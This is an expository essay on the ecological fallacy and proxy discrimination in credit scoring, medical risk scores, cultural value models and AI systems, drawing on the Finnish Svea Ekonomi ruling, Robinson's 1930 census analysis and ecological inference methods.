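# Judging individuals by the statistics of their place or culture: the ecological fallacy and proxy discrimination in machine decisions

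## How place and culture enter a machine's decision

In the broad sense, the ecological fallacy is the mistake of ascribing a statistic about a group to one of its members. Statisticians also use the term in a stricter sense, for inferring that a correlation between group averages or rates (an ecological correlation) also holds between individuals. Proxy discrimination disadvantages a legally protected group, such as an ethnic minority, through information that does not name the group but tends to go with it, as an address can.

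Both problems are older than computers. They matter for automated decisions because banks, insurers, public offices and chatbot makers use software to score, select or advise people, and that software often uses a place parameter or a culture parameter. These are inputs that record or infer where a person lives or comes from, or which culture they belong to. Such an input is usually based on a group statistic, a number such as an average or a rate that describes a group rather than any one member.

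### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials on credit from an online shop. He lived in a sparsely populated rural area, spoke Finnish as his mother tongue, and had no payment defaults in the lender's own records or in the register of defaults. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first said it did not have to give him reasons. It then explained that it had used a statistical score and that such scores do not account for the individual's creditworthiness. It agreed that the result could therefore differ a good deal from his real profile and that this might seem unfair to him.

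The man had no defaults on record, so the scoring system used his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It used population data to find the share of each group with a poor credit record, and gave fewer points to groups where bad records were more common. Men default more often than women, so men got fewer points. Finnish speakers got fewer points than members of the country's Swedish-speaking minority. Svea Ekonomi did not ask for the man's income on the application or look into it. He would have passed the credit scoring if he had been either a woman or a Swedish speaker.

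The man complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year, failed to settle the matter and took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The Tribunal's decision (216/2017) is dated 21 March 2018, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The Tribunal prohibited the company from continuing to score applicants this way. It classed the practice as direct multiple discrimination, as Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) reports, and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros, payable only if the company failed to change its policy within six months.

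*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) quotes parts of the Tribunal's reasoning. The Tribunal accepted that lending is a business and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But it held that creditworthiness means the individual's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and that a lender who decides solely on the behaviour and characteristics of other people has not assessed it. It ruled out gender without exception, but thought age might count for young people with a short credit history. The Tribunal rejected residence because the company had not shown that general data about an area would "prove anything of the loan repayment capacity of an individual resident". It rejected mother tongue because scoring by it leads in practice to "segregation on ethnic lines", and it saw no compelling argument for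 that.

AlgorithmWatch reports the point about residence too strongly when it says that nobody can deduce anyone's ability to repay from a place of residence, even with statistical methods. If defaults are more common in one district than in another, a resident picked at random from the first is somewhat more likely to default, and a statistician can estimate by how much. The passage that Sargeant and Magnusson quote is narrower and safer, because it concerns what can be proved about one resident. The ruling did not ban statistics from lending. On AlgorithmWatch's reading, a lender may still calculate a score for someone without a credit history, as long as the decision does not rest on the score alone. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, likewise says that lenders may use statistical methods to complement verified information about a customer's finances.

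Svea Ekonomi's country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset in 2018 that the company always makes an overall assessment, that residence was one of several components, and that no outside body could set its criteria. He added that the whole industry used similar scoring. In a statement published by Equinet, the Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, agreed that the procedure was nothing out of the ordinary, but called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting. The company announced an appeal but then let the decision stand.

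The lender has a partial defense, because credit of this kind comes with a purchase, and Sargeant and Magnusson note that this makes detailed inquiries difficult or even impossible. Few shoppers will look for their payslips during an online checkout. But checking a consumer's finances has since become easier. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that all the lenders the supervisor questioned about unsecured consumer credit in 2025 were using the Positive Credit Register, a database that holds consumers' existing loans and their income over the past twelve months. Some of these lenders had never checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

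### Two failures in one score

The score went wrong about residence and about language for different reasons. The error about residence was the ecological fallacy in its broad sense. As an invented example, suppose 8 in 100 adults in the man's area have a bad credit record, compared with 4 in 100 in the nearest city. The other 92 rural adults have clean records, but living in the area lowers their scores too.

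Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker treats a person according to their group's average because information about the person is missing or costly. A lender that does this can fairly say that it is estimating an applicant's risk, not claiming that the applicant will default. But the practice becomes a fallacy when the decision-maker treats the group's rate as though it settled the individual's case. A lender comes very close to that when it refuses someone on group rates alone, though asking about their income might have changed the decision.

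With mother tongue the trouble was that language stood in for ethnicity. A trait on which the law forbids unequal treatment is a protected characteristic, and ethnic origin and religion are standard examples. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. (Some authors speak of proxy discrimination only where the input is useful to the decision-maker because of that link.)

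European and British law divide discrimination into two kinds. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic; the nearest term in the United States is disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, roughly the American disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop that hires only people above a certain height because its shelves are high, which turns away more women than men even though the rule is the same for everyone.

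The legal category a case falls under depends partly on the statute. The Finnish Non-Discrimination Act, as FIN-FSA summarises it, lists language alongside age, origin, nationality, religion and several other grounds, and ends with "other personal characteristics". The Tribunal could therefore treat a penalty for speaking Finnish as direct discrimination without proving a link with ethnicity, though it pointed to one. The British Equality Act lists nine characteristics, including race and religion or belief but not language or residence, so an applicant in Britain would have to connect the language to race.

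Either failure can occur without the other. The height rule involves no ecological fallacy, because the shop measures each applicant without assuming that anyone has the average height of women or men. A place parameter can work the same way. A supermarket might offer same-day delivery only within ten kilometres of its warehouse, and most residents of a district just beyond that line might belong to one ethnic minority. Every household in the district really is outside the limit, but the rule still leaves the minority residents there without same-day delivery.

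For the opposite case, imagine that town and country have the same mix of ethnic origins, religions, ages and sexes, and that a lender gives everyone in the country a lower score. An address then carries no information about these traits, so it cannot be a proxy for them, but a careful farmer still gets a lower score because his neighbours defaulted. Sargeant and Magnusson give an example closer to current practice, in which a lender rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The type of phone may be related to income in general but be of little use in predicting whether this applicant will repay. British law would allow the rejection, since income is not a protected characteristic.

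In separate proceedings, the Data Protection Ombudsman, a different Finnish authority, objected to an upper age limit in Svea Ekonomi's automated credit decisions because, according to the EDPB notice, age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. The company was applying a group's statistic to individual members, and it used the protected characteristic openly rather than through a proxy.

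The remedies also differ. Asking the farmer for his income would correct the fallacy in his case, but no amount of accurate information about the households beyond the ten-kilometre line would get them a delivery. A lender that deletes mother tongue from its score removes one proxy for ethnicity but does not help the rural applicant.

### Four routes into a decision

Place and culture parameters get into decisions by at least four routes, some much easier for an outsider to find than others. The plainest is an explicit input to a score, as in the Finnish system, which used mother tongue and residence. An investigator who has the scoring rule can change only one entry and see whether the decision changes. Changing the man's sex to female, or his mother tongue from Finnish to Swedish, turns the refusal into an approval. For residence, AlgorithmWatch says only that he scored lower than he would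 have in a more urban area, so his address lowered his score but may not have decided the case.

An area statistic attached to an address is harder to spot. The applicant supplies his address, which is a fact about him. The software converts it into a postcode or census district and looks up a figure for that district, such as the share of residents with payment defaults. It then adds the figure to his file alongside his age and debts, as if it were another fact about him. Two applicants with identical finances who live on opposite sides of a district boundary therefore have different files.

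In February 2017 MTV Uutiset reported a complaint of this kind against Svea Ekonomi. An applicant without a default entry said that the company had refused him because insolvency was statistically common where he lived. According to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, the company had said that it made no individual assessment and relied exclusively on statistics about the place. Väre denied this, saying that the company always assessed the individual and that the customer had probably misunderstood a badly worded message. The Ombudsman was also worried that unequal treatment by residence, besides being direct discrimination, would make indirect discrimination by ethnic origin possible. If an ethnic minority lives mainly in districts with high default rates, judging applicants by a single area statistic produces both the ecological fallacy and proxy discrimination.

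Place and culture could also enter a decision through a function meant to represent human values, though this is more speculative. Some researchers want to give an AI system an explicit utility function, a formula that scores how desirable each possible course of events is, and have the system choose whichever scores highest. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) ask what such a formula must contain so that its results don't offend people's moral intuitions.

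The argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control and regulation. One theorem holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, so a function that is supposed to respect moral intuitions has to model them. The law of requisite variety adds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it will meet. If people's intuitions vary with something the function leaves out, an adversary can construct a case that the function rates as acceptable but most people find appalling.

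Aliman and Kester turn to neuroscience and psychology to explain what intuitions vary with. They favour theories in which the brain builds a moral judgement out of bodily feeling, the surroundings and past experience, so the judgement depends on who is judging. They conclude that the function must include emotional parameters, and they suggest that cultural, social and "socio-geographical" ones could be crucial too. Their companion paper, *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), cites the Moral Machine experiment, which put dilemmas about self-driving cars to people in many countries and found substantial cultural variation in the answers.

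The formula they propose, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$u_n = w_{n1}\,f_{n1}(C_1)+\dots+w_{nk}\,f_{nk}(C_k),\qquad U = u_1+\dots+u_N .$$

Here $u_n$ is person $n$'s rating of an event in which an action changes the world from one state to another, and $U$ is the rating for society as a whole. Each $C_i$ is a cluster of related, measurable parameters, and some clusters may be cultural. Person $n$ chooses a function $f_{ni}$, straight or curved, that turns the parameters into a value, and a weight $w_{ni}$ for how much that cluster should matter. Each person's weights add up to 1, and the formula sums the results over all $N$ members of society. Aliman and Kester compare this to a vote. People can have different preferences, but they have to agree on the list of parameters, the method of adding up and a way to check afterwards whether the system has served them well.

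Including a cultural parameter in this formula is therefore not an ecological fallacy by itself. A woman whose neighbours all prize tradition can give tradition a weight of zero, and the formula will use that weight. The fallacy occurs when someone else sets her weights, using her group's average or an expert's view of what people like her want.

A small invented example shows when this does damage. Three people belong to one culture, and there are two clusters, duty to family and personal privacy. The three people give family duty weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and give privacy the rest. One action serves family duty fully and privacy not at all (values of 1 and 0), and another does the reverse. With each person's own weights, the family action scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8 and the privacy action scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.2. If all three instead have their culture's average weights of 0.6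 and 0.4, the totals are still 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The substitution therefore makes no difference to a policy that binds all three people, provided that the average is correct and they share the same functions $f$. It does matter when the system acts for the third person alone, for instance when it decides whether to tell her relatives that she is ill. Her own weights favour silence by 0.9 to 0.1, while the average of her culture favours telling them by 0.6 to 0.4.

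Aliman and Kester leave room for this substitution. They use weights partly because, as they concede, asking people to rate every possible event would not scale, but even weights require an answer from every member of society. In an aside, they allow that a panel of representative experts, for example from the legislature, could write the function in society's place. Experts who decide what the members of a culture want are again using a group statistic, perhaps one that nobody has measured. The paper is a proposal without experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often a working system would drift from personal weights to group weights, though the difficulty of asking everyone makes the drift easy to imagine.

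Place and culture can affect the output of a language model, a system that produces text by continuing the text it receives, without an address field or a value function. The user's name, the language of the question, a town mentioned in passing and any location that the service's operator passes along can all become part of the text the model continues. If most people with a certain name in its training data followed one religion, the answer may tilt towards that religion even though no developer decided that religion should count. An auditor then has no field to delete or weight to read off, and so has to ask the same question many times, changing only the name or the place, and compare the answers.

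### Facts about a place and claims about a person

Location is still useful for answering questions about the place itself. Someone who asks a chatbot which number to dial for an ambulance needs the number that works where they are, 112 in Finland and 911 in the United States, whatever their religion or mother tongue. But location gives little or no evidence that the person is Lutheran, or honest, or would want the family to hear the diagnosis first.

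One way to tell facts about a place from guesses about a person is to imagine someone else at the same address. The emergency number, the speed limit outside and the height of the river stay the same, but religion, honesty and wishes may all change. A system can still get a fact about a place wrong, for instance when a traveller's phone reports their home country, but then it has mistaken the location without inferring anything about the traveller from what other people are like.

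The same input can be relevant to one decision and a proxy in another. Sargeant and Magnusson compare two uses of a postcode. An insurer covering homes against flooding learns from it about the terrain and past floods, which are among the true causes of the risk. A university that selects applicants by postcode learns nothing about their merit, and the postcode probably stands in for race or for social and economic position. A list of permitted and forbidden inputs that ignored the purpose of each decision would get one of these cases wrong.

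Credit decisions mostly resemble the university's. Whether a man repays depends on his earnings, debts and habits, which would be different for another tenant at the same address. The closure of a town's only mill is a harder case, because it is a fact about the place that changes the prospects of many people who live there. But it affects them very unevenly. The mill worker may miss his payments, while the retired teacher next door draws the same pension as before, and the lender can ask applicants which situation they are in.

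## Why a pattern across areas need not hold for the people in them

Companies and governments usually have data about places in the form of totals and averages, such as a district's default rate or its share of immigrants. These figures don't show who in each district failed to pay. If default rates are higher in districts where more immigrants live, it is still possible that the immigrants all paid on time and only their neighbours defaulted. Concluding from the district figures that immigrants default more often than other people is an example of the ecological fallacy in the strict sense, which is inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between group statistics.

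The sociologist Hanan Selvin coined the term "ecological fallacy" in 1958, but the warning is older. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who point to a 1939 article by E. L. Thorndike. In 1950, W. S. Robinson of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the demonstration that changed how social scientists worked.

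### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census, which counted 97 million people aged ten and over, to correlate illiteracy with race and then with foreign birth. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means two things have no straight-line relation and 1 means they rise together in an exact straight line.

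Robinson calculated each correlation at three levels. For the individual correlation, he compared people by whether they were literate or illiterate, Black or white, and foreign-born or native. For the ecological correlations, he compared the percentages of people in these categories across the 48 states and across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are groups of neighbouring states such as New England.

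| Illiteracy correlated with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In Robinson's counts, about 16% of Black Americans were illiterate, against 3% of whites. That is a large gap, but the other 84% of Black Americans could read, and illiterate whites outnumbered illiterate Black people by 2.4 million to 1.5 million. Race was therefore a much weaker predictor of whether a person could read than the 0.946 would suggest if it described individuals.

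For foreign birth, the pattern across states even ran in the opposite direction from the pattern across individuals. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were illiterate about three times as often as natives (9.9% against 3.1%). In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state data, and they corrected the correlation across states from −0.526 to −0.46.

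Ecological and individual correlations can differ because they use different parts of the same table. In Robinson's count, New England had 6,702,000 people, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. An ecological correlation uses only those totals, which would be the same whether all or none of the 76,000 Black people could read. The individual correlation depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate, which was 4,000.

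Robinson did not explain why the sign of the correlation changed for foreign birth, but it changed because of where immigrants settled. Most lived in the Northeast, around the Great Lakes and on the Pacific coast, where native-born people were more likely to have gone to a decent school. In the four divisions that cover those regions, 2.7% of people were illiterate, compared with 5.8% in the other five, which include the whole South.

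Two invented states show how this can happen. In the northern state, 20% of people are immigrants. Illiteracy there is 10% among immigrants and 2% among natives, or 3.6% overall. In the southern state, only 2% of people are immigrants, and illiteracy is 12% among immigrants and 8% among natives, or 8.1% overall. Immigrants have a higher illiteracy rate than natives in both states, yet the state with ten times the share of immigrants has less than half the overall rate. The overall rates mostly reflect the schooling of natives.

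### Taking the correlation apart

Robinson also stated the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Each person's value on some variable $x$ is the average of their area plus their own deviation from that average, and the same goes for a second variable $y$. The deviations in every area add up to zero, so nothing is left over when the covariance (the unstandardised form of a correlation) splits into a part between areas and a part within them:

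$$\operatorname{cov}(x,y)=\operatorname{cov}(\bar x,\bar y)+\operatorname{cov}(x-\bar x,\;y-\bar y).$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the person's area. Now let $a^2$ be the share of the variance of $x$ that lies between areas, and $b^2$ the same share for $y$. The area averages of $x$ then have a standard deviation $a$ times that of $x$ itself, and the personal deviations have one $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ times as large. Dividing the equation by the two overall standard deviations gives

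$$r = a\,b\,r_e+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}\;r_w ,$$

where $r$ is the individual correlation, $r_e$ the ecological correlation (with each area counted according to its population) and $r_w$ the correlation among people within areas.

Suppose that $a = b = 0.3$, so that 9% of the variance of each variable lies between areas. Suppose also that the area averages correlate at 0.8 and that the correlation among people within areas is −0.05. The first term is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072 and the second is 0.91 × (−0.05) = −0.0455, so the individual correlation is 0.0265. An analyst who saw only the area averages would report a strong relation, though there is practically none among individuals. Even a perfect correlation between the area averages would add only 0.09 to the individual correlation.

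The formula also confirms the account of the immigrants. If $r$ is 0.118 and $r_e$ is negative, the first term is negative, so $r_w$ must be higher than 0.118. Foreign birth and illiteracy were therefore more strongly correlated within divisions than in the country as a whole.

Robinson argued that the ecological and individual correlations could be equal only if the correlation within areas were at least as high as the overall one. He held that all available evidence was against this, since areas are more uniform than the whole population, but his second example, on foreign birth, is a counterexample. His conclusion that an ecological correlation is almost certainly not equal to the individual one still holds, because in that example the two differ even in sign.

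An ecological correlation near zero can also mislead about individuals. A British study from 1995–96 compared general practices and found no correlation between how often they prescribed the antibiotic trimethoprim and how often they saw bacteria resistant to it. A follow-up using individual patient records found that patients who had taken the drug before were more likely to have resistant bacteria.

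### What happens when someone redraws the map

Robinson's coefficients were larger for nine divisions than for 48 states, and C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl had noticed the same tendency in 1934. Merging areas averages out the differences between them, so $a$ and $b$ shrink. The individual correlation stays the same because the data on each person do not change, so the ecological correlation usually grows.

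For instance, suppose $r$ is 0.2, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, and the correlation within areas is 0.15. The ecological correlation is then (0.2 − 0.75 × 0.15) / 0.25 = 0.35. If merging areas lowers $a$ and $b$ to 0.3 and raises the correlation within the new, more mixed areas to 0.155, the ecological correlation becomes (0.2 − 0.91 × 0.155) / 0.09, or about 0.65.

Moving the boundaries between areas can change a correlation even when the number of areas stays fixed. Across Iowa's 99 counties, the Republican share of the vote had a correlation of about 0.35 with the share of people over 65. In 1979 Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor combined these counties into larger zones in many different ways. With 72 zones, they could get any correlation from −0.58 to 0.93, depending on which neighbouring counties they joined. Geographers call this dependence on the size and shape of areas the modifiable areal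 unit problem.

Simple averages also depend on how the areas are drawn. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, gives the non-white share of the population of Washington, D.C. as 69%. The average is 72% across its census tracts and 56% across its zip codes. Weighting each area by its population would give 69% in both cases, so the differences arise because a simple average counts a nearly empty zip code as much as a crowded one.

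When a decision about someone uses statistics for their district, the result can depend on where the district's boundaries are drawn. Suppose 4% of residents on one street have defaulted, and the streets on either side, each with the same number of residents, have default rates of 2% and 10%. If the street shares a district with the first neighbor, its residents are assigned a default rate of 3%. If it shares one with the second, they are assigned 7%. Postal services draw postcodes to deliver letters, so there is no reason to expect the boundaries to separate good borrowers from bad ones.

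### A heart-risk score in London

In the statistics magazine Significance, Susan Watt describes a 67-year-old woman in west London who went for a routine check-up. Her practice entered her details into QRISK3, a model that British family doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and got 12.1%. The practice prescribes statins, which lower cholesterol, to anyone above 10%, so it prescribed them to her, although her cholesterol was normal. If only her postcode had been different, she could have scored below 10%.

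QRISK3 uses the postcode to look up the Townsend score, a deprivation index that rises with unemployment and falls with car and home ownership. Londoners often rent, and many don't own a car because they have little need of one, so a city district can score as deprived even if its residents are not poor. The score also doesn't show whether a particular patient rents, has a car or has ever been out of work.

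Watt presents the case as an ecological fallacy, which is right in the broad sense of the term but not in the strict one. The developers of QRISK3 estimated the effect of deprivation by following individual patients, not by comparing the heart-disease rates of whole districts. The weight they gave it is an average over people who lived in such postcodes, and the mistake is to treat that average as a finding about one of them. Watt also does not show that 12.1% was too high. Age strongly affects any score of this kind, and a person with normal cholesterol can still have a heart attack.

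The score uses postcode because doctors had been prescribing too few preventive medicines in deprived areas, and the postcode-based index raises scores there. Without the index, some patients in London would avoid unnecessary medicine, but some poorer patients elsewhere would not get medicine they need. Individual scores are also uncertain for other reasons. Researchers at the University of Manchester found in 2019 that a patient with a predicted risk of 10% could have a risk anywhere from 7.2% to 13.7%, depending on which practice they came from. Watt advises doctors and patients to discuss the actual causes of risk before they act on the score.

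### Hofstede's warning about countries

Culture parameters raise the same problem, but for countries instead of districts. The best-known come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries filled in around 1970. He averaged the answers by country and grouped questions whose averages rose and fell together across countries into dimensions such as individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept that power is unequal.

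Hofstede warned that these dimensions describe countries, not persons, and called the confusion an ecological fallacy. His reason was not only that people differ from their country's average. Answers to the questions behind a power-distance score correlate across countries but hardly at all across individuals. An employee who is afraid to contradict the boss, for example, is not noticeably more likely to give the other "high power distance" answers. The country's score is therefore not an average of a trait that individuals have, as average height is.

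A correlation between two of Hofstede's dimensions across countries also need not hold among individuals. Countries that score high on power distance tend to score low on individualism, but inferring from this that a deferential person puts the group first would be the ecological fallacy in the strict sense. *Cross-race Misaggregation* extends the warning to any hypothesis about people that researchers test on averages of countries or US states, and adds that a measure may not mean the same thing in every country. Software that looks up a user's country in Hofstede's table and adjusts its manner to match makes the mistake he described.

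### When the place itself has an effect

Robinson's formula doesn't show that only individual data are worth analysing, though many readers took it that way. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) used his own example to argue against that reading in *Revisiting Robinson*. They reanalysed illiteracy in the 1930 census with a multilevel model, a regression that estimates the effects of personal traits and of states at the same time. The model included each person's race and whether they were born abroad, and whether each state had Jim Crow laws that segregated its schools.

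Illiteracy rates differed greatly between states, and the mix of groups living in each state did not account for the differences. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the link between a person's race or birthplace and illiteracy became considerably weaker. According to Harvard Medical School, illiteracy was higher among both Black and white people in states with segregation laws, but the effect was stronger for Black people. An analysis of individuals alone would have attributed to race what was partly due to the state's schools. Subramanian and colleagues call this error the individualistic fallacy.

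States with Jim Crow laws had much else in common, including poverty, so the model can't show how much of the effect came from the laws. But Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) report in *Response*, their reply to commentators, that J. Michael Oakes got the same result after adding socio-economic facts about individuals to the analysis, even though he disputed other parts of their original paper.

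Glenn Firebaugh gave the example of the 1968 US presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace got a higher share of the vote in regions where more Black people lived. Surveys showed that Black people were less likely than others to vote for him. White people in those regions must therefore have been more likely to vote for Wallace than white people elsewhere, so the regional pattern reflected a real effect of place on white voters.

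So a place can affect the people in it, and including an area measure in a model is not the strict fallacy if its makers fitted the model to individual outcomes. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* criticises medical researchers for often apologising for the ecological fallacy even in studies of this kind. But the effect of a place may differ from group to group, as it did with segregation and with Wallace. A score that adds the same number of points for every resident of an area will then be wrong for most of them.

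### Recovering individual behaviour from totals

Sometimes there are no individual data. Ballots are secret, for example, so researchers who want to know how members of a minority voted have to infer it from each polling station's results and the make-up of its electorate. Statisticians call this ecological inference. Researchers who want a single figure instead of a range of possible figures have to make assumptions about how the groups behave.

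In 1953, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis proposed using an area's totals to calculate the lowest and highest rates possible for each group. In New England, anywhere from none to all of the 76,000 Black residents could have been illiterate, so the bounds on their illiteracy rate, 0% and 100%, are useless. But between 168,000 and 244,000 of the other 6,626,000 residents must have been illiterate, a rate between 2.5% and 3.7%. The actual rate was 3.6%. These bounds assume only that the totals are correct. They are narrow for a group that makes up nearly all of an area and tend to be wide for a small minority, which is often the group the researcher is asking about.

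Leo Goodman's method, also from 1953, gives a single figure for each group. It assumes that each group behaves the same way everywhere, apart from chance. If men vote at one fixed rate and women at another, a polling station's turnout depends only on its share of men, and a regression of turnout on that share across stations estimates both rates.

Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, give an example that shows how this fails. In one polling station 20% of the voters on the roll are men and turnout is 70%. In another 60% are men and turnout is 40%. Goodman's method has to solve

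$$0.2\,m+0.8\,f=0.7,\qquad 0.6\,m+0.4\,f=0.4,$$

where $m$ and $f$ are the turnout rates of men and women. The solution is 10% for men and 85% for women. In fact men voted more than women in both stations, by 75% to 69% in the first and by 50% to 25% in the second. Both sexes stayed at home more in the second station, which happened to have more men. The bounds would not have exposed the error, because in both stations 10% and 85% are possible rates.

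According to Gnaldi and colleagues, estimates of a group's rate of behaviour from area totals are unbiased if and only if that rate is uncorrelated with the groups' shares of the population across areas. The rate may vary between areas for other reasons. We can't check this condition from area totals, because a regression always produces residuals that are uncorrelated with the group shares, whether or not the true errors are.

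This condition is often doubtful. *Bias in Ecological Regression* gives the example of districts where a minority predominates. These districts may also be poorer, so members of the majority who live there may vote differently from those elsewhere. The condition also fails for the Wallace vote, because white support for him rose with the Black share of the population. Goodman's regression would therefore have credited some of that support to Black voters.

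Gary King's 1997 method combines the two earlier ones. It uses the bounds for every area and lets the groups' rates vary from one area to the next. In its basic form, it assumes that the rates follow a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%, that they are unrelated to the make-up of the area (essentially Goodman's condition), and that neighbouring areas are no more alike than distant ones.

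McCue recounts that publicity for King's book presented it as the solution to political science's oldest methodological problem, and that a public dispute with David Freedman and three other statisticians followed. Freedman's group tested King's method on data where they knew the individual answers, and found that it gave much the same estimates as ordinary ecological regression and that both were far from the truth. Ecological methods did better in a New Orleans mayoral election, where most of them came closer than survey data to the true registration rates of racial groups.

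Gnaldi and colleagues tested three ecological methods, including Goodman's and a version of King's, on a hard case, the Democratic Party's 2012 primary in Palermo. They had the sex, age and turnout of each of 564,405 eligible voters, whom they grouped into 593 polling stations. All three methods gave estimates substantially different from the true figures. Turnout within each group of sex and age was highly correlated with that group's share of the station's voters, which violated the condition that the two be uncorrelated. Including those shares in the model did not remove the bias, because sex and age were such poor predictors of who voted.

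A lender or an insurer seldom has to infer individual behaviour from area totals, as election researchers do because ballots are secret. It knows which of its own customers repaid or made a claim, so it can check directly whether a pattern across postcodes also holds among the people who live in them.

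## How much a group average says about one person

Suppose a lender finds in its records that 12% of its borrowers in one district default, compared with 6% elsewhere. Because it counted individual borrowers, only the broad sense of the ecological fallacy is at issue. If it refuses everyone in the district, 88 of every 100 people it turns away would have repaid.

The lender may still gain from the refusals. If it earns €100 on each borrower who repays and loses €1,000 on each who defaults, 100 loans elsewhere bring a profit of €3,400, while 100 loans in the district bring a loss of €3,200. The default rate is correct and useful for a decision about 100 residents taken together, but it is a poor guide to any one of them, because a resident of either area will most likely repay.

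### Differences between groups and within them

How much a group average says about a member depends on how much the members differ from one another. Variance, the average squared distance from the overall mean, measures all the differences among people. One part of it lies between the group averages (between-group variance) and the rest lies among members of the same group (within-group variance). The between-group share is

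$$s=\frac{\text{between-group variance}}{\text{total variance}},$$

which is the quantity $a^2$ in Robinson's formula.

Guessing the overall average for everybody gives a typical error of one standard deviation. Guessing each person's group average instead multiplies that error by $\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. If that share is 10%, the factor is √0.9, or about 0.95, so knowing the group reduces the typical error by only about 5%. Halving the error would require a share of 75%.

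If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and half the borrowers live in the district, the overall default rate is 9% and the total variance is 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.082. Each area's rate is 0.03 away from the overall rate, so the between-group variance is 0.03² = 0.0009. The district's doubled default rate therefore accounts for only about 1% of the variance in defaults among the lender's borrowers.

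Another way to see the overlap is to draw one person at random from each of two groups and ask how often the member of the higher group comes out ahead. These figures assume two groups of equal size, with bell-shaped distributions and the same spread:

| Between-group share | Knowing the group narrows the typical error by | Member of the higher group comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 56% of the time |
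| 6% | 3% | 64% |
| 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 20% | 11% | 76% |
| 50% | 29% | 92% |

The 6% row describes groups whose averages are half a standard deviation apart. Many researchers would call that a medium-sized difference, but if you pick one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group will have the lower score more than a third of the time.

The same difference looks much larger at the extremes. About 2.3% of the lower group are more than two standard deviations above that group's average. About 6.7% of the higher group are above the same cutoff, nearly three times the share. Someone who meets only people above the cutoff will see a lopsided mix and may conclude that the groups hardly overlap.

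### Values across countries

For culture parameters, differences between groups often account for only a small share of the variation. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three sets of surveys, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Schwartz (2014) wrote in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* that values vary much more within countries than between them.

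Hofstede calculated that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the variance in IBM employees' answers to his survey, according to *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013). Knowing an employee's nationality would therefore reduce the typical error in guessing that person's answers by 2%. The same article cites a review of cross-national studies of individualism and collectivism in which country explained only 1.2% of the variance.

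These percentages probably understate how much countries differ in lasting values. A person's answer to one survey question also depends on mood and on how they read the question, and that noise adds to the measured variation within each country. If half the variance in the answers were noise, a between-country share of 4.2% for the answers would mean 8.4% for the values behind them. Even then, knowing a person's nationality would reduce the error in guessing their values by only about 4%.

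*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework and found a much larger share of the variation in values between countries, about 20%, with about 80% within them. But each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers, and averaging removes most of the differences among the people in a sample.

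Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the variance among people lies between countries, 20% between kinds of people within a country, such as students and managers, and 75% among people of the same kind. If each sample contains 100 people of one kind, averaging reduces the 75 to 0.75 and leaves the 5 and the 20 unchanged. Countries then account for 5 / (5 + 20 + 0.75), or 19%, of the variance among sample averages, but only 5% of the variance among people. The result of Taras and colleagues is therefore compatible with the much smaller percentages for individuals.

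Taras and colleagues also found that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. In the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), Taras said he could predict someone's values fairly accurately from their income, but would probably be wrong if he predicted them from their nationality. The pooled data can't support such a prediction, because they relate a sample's typical social position to its average values. Inferring from them that income predicts one person's values is the ecological fallacy in the strict sense.

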